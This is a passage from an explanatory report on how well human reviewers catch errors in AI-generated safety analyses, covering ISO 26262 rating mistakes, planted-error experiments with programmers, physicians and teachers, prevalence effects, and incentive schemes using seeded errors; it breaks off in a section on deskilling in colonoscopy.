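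Wrong risk ratings can look reasonable when each is read by itself. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, the engineer rates exposure (E) from 1 to 4, and severity (S) and controllability (C) from 1 to 3. A higher C means that the people involved are less able to avoid the harm. For these ratings, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three numbers:

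E + S + C = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM

Level D carries the strictest requirements, while QM means ordinary quality management is enough. The engineers rated controllability as 1 because the driver had room to react, which made the total 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, or level B. The model gave the same exposure and severity but wrongly rated controllability as 3, which raised the total to 10 and the result by two levels, to D.

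That error would waste money, but the models also often made the opposite error, which removes protection. They assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that engineers had placed in levels A to C, and to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first.

Follow-up questions can also lead the model to change a correct rating to a wrong one. ChatGPT initially gave Iyenghar the correct required performance level, d, for a transport vehicle hitting a worker. The experts then asked it to reassess the risk with better obstacle detection and other protective measures, and it lowered the level to c. Iyenghar attributes the error to the model underestimating how severe and frequent such encounters are. The question was also partly circular, because the required level determines how reliable the obstacle detection must be, so the presence of that detection is a poor reason to lower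 the level.

Some AI-generated safety analyses contain broken links between a hazard and the requirement that should prevent it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, each of which has to lead back to a hazard, so there are many places where a link can break. Simple prompts make the links harder to follow. Fraunhofer IKS notes that a request to "list hazards" often produces inconsistently structured output.

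An AI-generated safety requirement can be linked to a hazard without preventing the accident, as in Iyenghar's weaving machine example. The main hazard was that the machine might restart while an operator's fingers were inside. The published solution is Safe Torque Off, a function that prevents the motor from producing turning force. ChatGPT first proposed interlocks, emergency stops and redundant circuits, but not Safe Torque Off. Iyenghar considers these proposals consistent with Safe Torque Off's purpose, which is fair for a suitable interlock. But an emergency stop helps only if someone presses it, and by then the machine may already have crushed the operator's fingers. Software can check that every hazard has a requirement, but a person still has to judge whether the requirement would prevent the accident.

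AI-generated analyses can omit anything from a detail to an entire system. In Idaho, the GPT-5.2 draft left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The researchers still gave the draft 3 out of 5 for completeness, which their scale defines as adequate. Lee and colleagues found a subtler gap in the HAZOP worksheets, where the proposed safeguards were mostly procedures. For the water tank, that would mean many instructions to check the gauge and too few devices that work without an operator.

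A missing detail can change a risk rating. In another car case, a car travels at 40 km/h, 33 metres behind a vehicle doing 20 km/h. The model's description has the car accelerating on a straight road and hitting the vehicle ahead, but it omits the 33 metres. That distance matters for controllability because it gives the driver about 6 seconds before a collision at the initial speeds, and less once the car accelerates. The engineers' version also mentions a downhill road, but the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it contains no slope, so some of the low scores may reflect information that the models never received.

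The Idaho draft had the same problem. Analysts complained about missing reactor parameters, but some were not yet in the engineering documents, and others were in tables and images that the retrieval software could not read. When a number is missing, reviewers therefore need to check what the model had access to, because a better prompt will not recover a table the software skipped.

### Why completeness has no answer key

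Experts can produce reference answers for some parts of a safety analysis. Two engineers, trained on the same definitions, independently reviewed each of Wu and colleagues' 3,000 cases and agreed about 90% of the time. A senior engineer resolved their disagreements. But the malfunction was given in every case, so the test could not measure whether a model would have identified it. Measuring whether an analysis is complete would require a list of everything that could go wrong, and Siddique gives three reasons why no such list exists.

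The right answer depends on where people use the system. Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot that moves its arm unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell and high in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients have limited mobility. The severity is critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not understand a warning signal. An answer key would need a separate entry for every setting, including those the manufacturer did not expect.

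Experts also disagree for legitimate reasons. They divide a system into different parts, work at different levels of detail and remember different accidents. Scoring an AI against one engineer's fault tree would therefore partly measure how closely it imitates that engineer. The car study found 90% agreement, but its engineers were reviewing entries in a fixed format, which leaves much less room for disagreement than starting an analysis from scratch.

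Finally, some failures appear only after deployment, often years after the design is settled. Companies could pool their incident records to fill some of the gaps, but they usually keep them private because of legal liability and intellectual property.

Researchers can still compare an AI's list with an expert's, as Lee and colleagues did, but the score may overstate or understate how well the AI did. Suppose a machine has 50 real hazards and the experts' list contains 40 of them. An AI lists 45 hazards, of which 36 are on the experts' list. Of the other 9, 3 are real hazards that the experts missed and 6 are spurious.

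| | Scored against the key | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards found | 36/40 = 90% | 39/50 = 78% |
| Share of listed items that are real | 36/45 = 80% | 39/45 = 87% |

The key makes the AI's list look more complete and less accurate than it is. An expert who checks the 9 unmatched items may recognise the 3 real hazards among them and add them to the key, which corrects the accuracy figure in the second row. The completeness figure in the first row stays too high, because the other 7 real hazards are on neither list and so are not counted.

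## How often do reviewers catch a wrong output?

To measure how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, researchers must know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant errors and count how many the reviewers correct. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, physicians and teachers because a hazard analysis has no answer key, which makes such a test hard to run on safety engineers. In the experiment most like an engineering review, programmers fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in AI-written code.

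### Hidden defects in AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious error that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a hidden defect that passed the test in the other two. The programmers could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the test before they could hand it over, but they were warned in the instructions that the test covered only basic functionality.

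One task was to add up the charges on a member's account. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the total should be $0 and the code gives $50.

One programmer left no usable record for one task, so there were 71 cases with a hidden defect. The researchers worked out how far the programmer in each case got.

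| What the programmer did | Cases | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 | |
| Made some check beyond the compulsory test | 65 | 6 relied on the test alone |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks; 2 fixed the defect by another route |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 checked an unrelated risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
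| Fixed the defect | 26 | 4 did not manage to repair it |

Programmers fixed two more defects in another way, at least one of them by reading the code directly, which brings the total to 28 of 71.

Only 6 of the 43 misses happened because the programmer skipped the check. In more than half, the programmer did check, but not for anything that could go wrong in that particular task. Some reran an existing example, and others asked the agent to "check" its own code. An engineer could easily make the same mistake with the water tank's fault tree by confirming that every branch is tidy without asking what happens if the gas valve fails to close.

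The catch rate also depended heavily on the defect. Programmers fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the code wrongly merged gym classes that ran back to back, and only 1 programmer in 12 fixed the error. The 39% is an average over six defects, so a different six could have given a much higher or lower figure.

After each task, the programmers rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Clinicians diagnosing autism showed a similar mismatch in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026). They were right 62.5% of the time when their decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0%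 when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second review.

Reviewers may be more likely to catch a wrong output when they report checking it more thoroughly than they usually do. Sixteen programmers each caught one of two hidden defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Comparing ratings between programmers was much less informative, since people use such scales differently.

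Programmers also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this does not prove that slower review works better.

### Flawed medical advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for half of the physicians.

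The score covered more than the final diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registered plan (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), required physicians to name three possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap between these averages is 11.6 percentage points, yet Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Subtracting the averages ignores any difference between the groups other than the advice. An adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that tries to allow for such differences, and it will exceed the raw gap if the group with flawed advice had some advantage. In a simple model of this kind,

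raw gap = effect of flawed advice + advantage of the group that received it

−11.6 = −14.0 + 2.4

The group given flawed advice would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the other group if both had received the same advice. A chance imbalance of that size would not be surprising with only 22 physicians in each group. The raw gap is well within the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference, which runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

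Both figures understate how much a wrong recommendation hurts, because they include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three cases would be about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. By the same reasoning, the second group would have been right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

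Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Some physicians therefore probably never read the planted errors, and the effect on those who consulted ChatGPT was presumably larger than the average. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done unaided.

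### Wrong marks on student work

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which tested whether people correct a mistake less often when they think an AI made it. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The teachers also had a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting.

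For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the suggested 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had. They measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
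|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger (the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384). The raw averages differ by 0.200, or about 14%. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and usual leniency, among other things.

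When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not show that the label was harmless. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The label mattered less than how much error remained under either label. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be 3 points off. Even with a checklist that revealed the answer, the average gap was about 1.5 points for harsh marks and more than 1.8 for lenient ones. Some teachers may have been reluctant to give anyone a 2, whatever the suggestion. No group marked the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot separate that reluctance from the influence of the 5.

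It is also unclear why teachers were less likely to correct harsh marks when the marks were labelled as AI-generated. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. However, the teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing a mark, so their answers may partly be justifications for that choice. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers rated the AI as less competent, less fair and less accountable than a human colleague. This seems at odds with the proposed explanation, but it suggests that reviewers who say they distrust AI may still defer to it.

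Reviewers can miss even large errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes a 2021 experiment in which 292 students predicted other people's maths test results from short profiles and a suggested answer. The students were less likely to adjust suggestions with larger errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. They had little independent evidence about the people in the profiles. An engineer should do better, but only if they check the output against evidence such as plant drawings.

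### What expertise, training and feedback changed

Knowledge of the subject helped in most of the experiments. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a similar pattern among radiologists in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. A hospital that compared these readers only on cases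 where the AI was right would hardly notice the difference in skill.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a smaller simulation in which radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the AI estimates were correct and 67.3% when they were deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents also read the images less accurately when the estimates were wrong, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same.

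It isn't safe to assume that reviewers who are familiar with AI or confident with technology catch more errors. Programmers who often delegated work to AI agents caught no more defects than those who rarely did. Among the Greek teachers, the extra deference to harsh AI marks was statistically significant for those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not for those who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or felt less comfortable with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, so this is weak evidence that technological confidence makes reviewers worse.

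There is less evidence about training. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may have helped, but no untrained physicians took part for comparison. The trial therefore shows that such a course is not sufficient protection, but not whether it is worth 20 hours. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that warning signals beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points in a later trial of 72 trained physicians. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the researchers are developing a course for teachers that covers when their judgment is likely to fail.

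Feedback looks more promising. Halfway through a session, Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had performed. The programmers then caught 18 of 35 hidden defects (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%). They made some extra check in about 91% of cases both before and after the feedback, but their checks became more effective, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Their confidence barely changed. Every programmer received feedback, so there was no comparison group, and practice may explain part of the improvement.

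An obvious failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so the rapid decline is still a hypothesis that needs testing.

### Planted errors and real ones

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in most workplaces. The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the programming tasks, the advice was wrong in half of the cases for physicians in the flawed-advice group, and every mark the teachers saw was wrong. People who see errors this often have good reason to be suspicious, and one programmer said that the feedback made them suspect a trap. The alarm software in the earlier example is wrong only 5% of the time, so its reviewers get much less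 warning.

The participants also had less at stake than an engineer who signs a safety document. One programmer admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and the teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Reviewers with real responsibility might therefore catch more wrong outputs, but responsibility would not help those who work hard on the wrong checks, as many of the programmers did.

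These experiments were too short to show how reviewers change over time. A teacher marked one exercise, and a physician worked for 75 minutes. Over a year, reviewers might learn which mistakes a system tends to make, or they might lose the habit of looking for them. None of the experiments can test Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice, because it concerns months and years.

The three main experiments probably differ most from safety engineering in the kind of error reviewers had to find. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had a written list of requirements, and even the ignored refunds contradicted something on it. The teachers had a checklist, but an engineer looking for a missing hazard has no such list to check against. None of the experiments recruited safety engineers, who would bring more relevant knowledge to a fault tree than teachers or programmers.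 They would still face a harder task, and their catch rate for missing hazards could well be lower than the programmers' 39%.

### Human-AI teams compared with AI alone

Reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 decisions right and a person working alone gets 70 right. When the person reviews the system's decisions, they correct 4 of its 10 errors but wrongly override 9 correct decisions. That leaves 6 + 9 = 15 errors, so the pair gets 85 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. People can override correct decisions because they give AI too little weight, as *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found among radiologists.

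*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 and found the same pattern on average. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the teams would have been 2.3 points behind the better of the two.

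Teams of a person and an AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when making decisions, and better when creating content. They outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the stronger of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, which gives some reason to think that the losses were disappearing.

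Newer experiments have not confirmed that. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduces that loss to −0.20. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

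These averages have limitations. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI did alone, and the rest cannot show whether adding a person helped. Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores also puts the team at a slight disadvantage, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. A team that was truly as good as the better of the two would tend to look slightly worse. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so some errors may remain.

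The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 results and finds that few gave participants much opportunity to learn, for example by telling them whether their decisions were right. Teams did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Safety engineers may have to wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

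## Why is checking harder when the system is rarely wrong?

The programmers, the teachers and the physicians given flawed advice all saw wrong outputs at least half the time. A reviewer of a good AI system may see one in 50, or one in 200. When errors are that rare, an odd-looking output is usually correct, careful checking seldom finds an error, and reviewers get little practice at spotting mistakes.

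### The threshold for objecting

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people decide whether something is there when the evidence is unclear. Applied to review, the theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when it passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine.

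How well the reviewer can tell the groups apart is called sensitivity, or d′. It is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for correct ones, measured in standard deviations. Suppose suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 for correct outputs and on 2 for wrong ones, so that d′ = 2. If p is the error prevalence, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes in total (missed errors plus false overrides) is

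threshold = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half of the outputs are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1, midway between the two averages. The reviewer catches 84% of the wrong outputs and overrides 16% of the correct ones. When 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to 2.95 and the same reviewer catches about 17% of the wrong outputs.

This reviewer is as diligent and able as before. An output with a suspicion of 2 has an 88% chance of being wrong when half of all outputs are wrong, but only a 13% chance when 2% are. At the lower rate, objecting to that output would usually be a mistake.

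But a missed hazard normally costs far more than a false override. If the reviewer counts each miss as 49 times as bad, the threshold falls back to 1 and the catch rate returns to 84%. In 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, the choices look like this:

| Reviewer's rule | Errors caught | False overrides | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Make the fewest mistakes in total | 34 | 16 | 182 |
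| Count a miss as 49 times as bad | 168 | 1,555 | 1,587 |

Under the last rule, nine out of ten objections are mistaken. Sorting out the mistaken ones would take about 260 hours at ten minutes each. That time may be worth spending to catch 134 more errors if each could cause an explosion, but not if most are spelling mistakes in a maintenance log.

Better evidence eases this trade-off. Comparing each alarm with an independent pressure gauge might raise the water tank operator's d′ from 2 to 3. At 2% prevalence, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes would then catch 58% of the errors, with about 25 false overrides. Telling the operator to be more careful would probably only move the threshold.

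A more accurate system is still worth having. The same reviewer would leave 1,587 mistakes in 10,000 outputs from a system that was wrong half the time, compared with 182 from one that was wrong 2% of the time. The reviewer removes a smaller share of the more accurate system's errors, but that system makes far fewer of them.

### The prevalence effect in experiments

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The 16 participants missed 18.2% of the hazards when half of the videos contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their sensitivity did not change significantly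 (d′ was 2.31 and 2.53), so under signal detection theory the extra misses reflect a higher threshold for reporting a hazard.

Someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.53 who wanted to make the fewest total errors would have missed about half of the hazards at 4% prevalence. The participants therefore raised their threshold for reporting a hazard less than they would have needed to minimize errors. In another experiment, where only 1% of the videos contained hazards, participants missed 56.9% of the hazards, although each person saw only five in that session.

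Before that last experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them. The warning made no significant difference, but 16 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

Feedback mattered much more. In the main experiment, participants learned after every video whether they had been right. When a new group got no feedback, the prevalence effect nearly vanished. That group missed 26.6% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%. Someone who sorts alarms and soon learns what caused each one may therefore be more exposed to the effect than an engineer who waits years to learn whether a hazard analysis was right. But an engineer who checks 40 entries against the plant drawings and finds them all correct has also had feedback, and may read the 41st less critically.

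Adding reviewers can make matters worse if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous "blast" cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three independent reviewers has a 40% chance of spotting an error, the chance that at least two of them spot it is

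0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35%

If one objection is enough to stop an output, the chance of catching an error rises to 78%, but reviewers also override more correct outputs. Engineering reviews that let any member raise a concern are closer to this rule.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images people saw came from a separate set with known answers, and the platform showed the correct answer after each one. The researchers set the share of blasts in this feedback set to either 20% or 50%. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

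When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, even though the images they had to label had not changed. An organisation can therefore influence a reviewer's threshold by choosing which examples to give feedback on.

The largest improvement came from correcting the answers afterwards. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image still missed 28% of the blasts when the feedback set had 20%. The participants who gave probabilities provided more to work with, because their errors had a pattern. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to fit a correction for each person, averaged nine corrected answers per image, and then corrected the average. Both corrections have the form

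ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β come from the images with known answers. After the first correction, the averages were still much too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% really were blasts. With α = 1 and β = 1.67, values chosen here for illustration, the formula turns 36% into 75%, and a "probably not" becomes a "probably". The second correction cut misses to about 9%, with only about 3% false alarms. Correcting each person's answers without correcting the average would have backfired, because individual misses rose to about 60%.

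This remedy suits work with many similar items, some of which have known answers. A control room where operators sort thousands of alarms could collect their probability estimates and correct them in the same way. The remedy would be of little use for a single hazard analysis, which has no set of known answers and seldom has nine reviewers. The participants also judged cells without an AI suggestion to accept or reject.

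Seeded errors also make mistakes less rare for the reviewer. Suppose 10% of the outputs a reviewer sees contain a seeded error, and 2% of the rest are wrong anyway. The reviewer then sees errors in 11.8% of outputs. With d′ = 2, the decision rule that minimizes total mistakes catches about 50% of the real errors, compared with 17% without seeding. In 10,000 real outputs, false overrides rise from 16 to about 220. This works only if the reviewer can't tell seeded errors from real ones.

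### Paying for attention

Reviewers may also check less because they so rarely find an error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a human-AI contracting paradox, in which keeping a person attentive costs more as the system becomes more reliable. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might rationally delay the better system, go without review and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

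Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result with a model in which the employer cannot see how hard the reviewer works. In a simple version, the system is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, corrects a wrong output with probability e, and bears an effort cost of e²/2. The final output is then correct with probability 1 − p + pe. If the employer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain is

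R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

This is largest when e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the errors, the employer has to pay the following amounts:

| Error prevalence | Pay per correct output (R) | Expected pay with no effort | Expected pay with effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.50 | 9.75 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 99.50 | 99.75 |

In both cases, the effort costs the reviewer 0.125 and earns an extra 0.25. The rest of the money pays for outputs the system got right by itself. Random spot checks have the same weakness, since nearly all the sampled outputs were right before the reviewer saw them.

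Yin and colleagues prove that any pay rule based only on the accuracy of the final outputs, x, eventually becomes too expensive as the system's errors become rarer, even if the rule pays much more as x approaches 100%. Extra effort barely changes x when errors are rare, because it matters only in the fraction p of cases where the system is wrong. To make the effort worthwhile, pay must therefore rise with x at a rate of at least some constant divided by p. The remaining error rate, 1 − x, shrinks along with p, so the required rate grows like 1/(1 − x). Adding up these increases as x approaches 1 gives a total that grows like ln(1/p), without limit.

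However, the logarithm grows slowly. As prevalence falls from 5% to 0.5%, ln(1/p) rises from 3.0 to 5.3, while the pay per correct output in the simple scheme rises tenfold. The proof also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows that p is 0.5% could instead offer a bonus of about 165 for each batch of 200 outputs without mistakes. In the same simple model, this bonus produces an effort of 0.5 for an expected pay of only about 0.50 per output. But the employer would have to find out whether all 200 outputs were correct, which is the work the reviewer was supposed to do.

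Yin and colleagues' own solution is to pay for seeded errors. The employer puts a seeded error in a share ρ of the outputs and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. The expected gain is now ρbe − e²/2, which is largest when

e = ρb

The formula no longer includes the system's error rate. With seeded errors in 5% of the outputs and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 whether the system is wrong in one case in 20 or one in 20,000. The expected bonus is 0.25 per output, and the employer must also pay for making the seeded errors and for the reviewer's time on them.

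### How far the incentive model applies

Much of the paradox depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. Suppose the employer pays the reviewer 0.40 per output and fines them 100 for each wrong output that gets through. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5. The expected fine is 0.25 per output, which leaves 0.15 to cover an effort cost of 0.125. The employer therefore gets the same attention for a net payment of 0.15 per output instead of 99.75.

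Few people would accept a job with fines 250 times as large as the pay for one output. But an engineer who could lose a licence or be prosecuted after an accident already faces similar penalties. The paradox therefore probably applies less to someone who signs a safety case than to someone paid per item to label images. The engineer's penalties usually come late and may punish bad luck, though, which weakens their effect on everyday checking.

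The model also assumes that reviewers know the error rate and weigh money against effort, but many engineers check carefully because they don't want anyone to get hurt. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while merely having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Yin and colleagues simulated reviewers who responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected, and their method still worked better than the alternatives. Because the reviewers were simulated, the result is little evidence of how real people would behave.

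Even a willing reviewer may not know what to look for. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, most misses happened because participants checked the wrong thing, so a bonus would not have prevented them.

The model does not include false overrides. In practice, a reviewer who earns a bonus for catching seeded errors has a reason to object more readily, particularly when the only choices are "approve" and "reject". The employer could deduct something for each false override, but too large a deduction would make reviewers reluctant to object at all.

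Reviewers must not be able to recognise the seeded errors. If they can, they will work hard on those outputs and ignore the rest. Partial recognition does less damage. If a reviewer thinks an ordinary output has a 4% chance of being seeded when the average is 5%, effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes by the system that someone later corrected, because these look exactly like its other mistakes. Altering correct outputs is easier on a large scale but more likely to leave clues.

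An organisation could delete a branch, such as the one for the gas valve, from a tank's finished fault tree and pay a bonus to the engineer who restores it. This would reward engineers for looking for omissions, which ordinary review seldom does. The exercise can cover only hazards that someone already knows about, so an engineer might become good at finding familiar gaps and still miss a new one. The organisation also has to keep the altered tree from reaching the people who build the tank.

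### Habituation in slow reviews

A threshold can shift within a half-hour session, but Stein, who writes about nuclear safety review, is most concerned about changes that may take months or years. A regulator may spend months on one technical review and years on a licence. Compared with a pilot in an emergency, its staff have time to think, several layers of colleagues and a duty to give written reasons, which should help them catch mistakes.

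Stein argues that the slow pace also creates risks. Reviewers may get so used to a reliable tool that they take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Long, dense submissions tempt reviewers to rely on the tool's summary, and the written reasons lose their value if they merely repeat it. A tool that is right 95% of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. A successful trial in the first month would therefore be weak evidence of how well people check after two years.

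Extra layers of review may help less than they seem to, because each reviewer can assume that someone else has looked at the evidence. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

These are predictions, and Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for them because few nuclear regulators have used AI this way for long. Most of the supporting studies come from aviation and medicine, where decisions take seconds or minutes. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet followed a group of safety reviewers for two years to see whether they come to catch a smaller share of errors.

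### Does using AI erode skill?

A habituated reviewer could still find the error by looking carefully, but someone who has lost the skill could not, even with more time or a larger bonus. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which more AI assistance can lower productivity when the model accounts for how people develop skill. This shows that the loss is possible, but measuring it requires observing people at work.

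The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, during the periods of about three months before and after the introduction.

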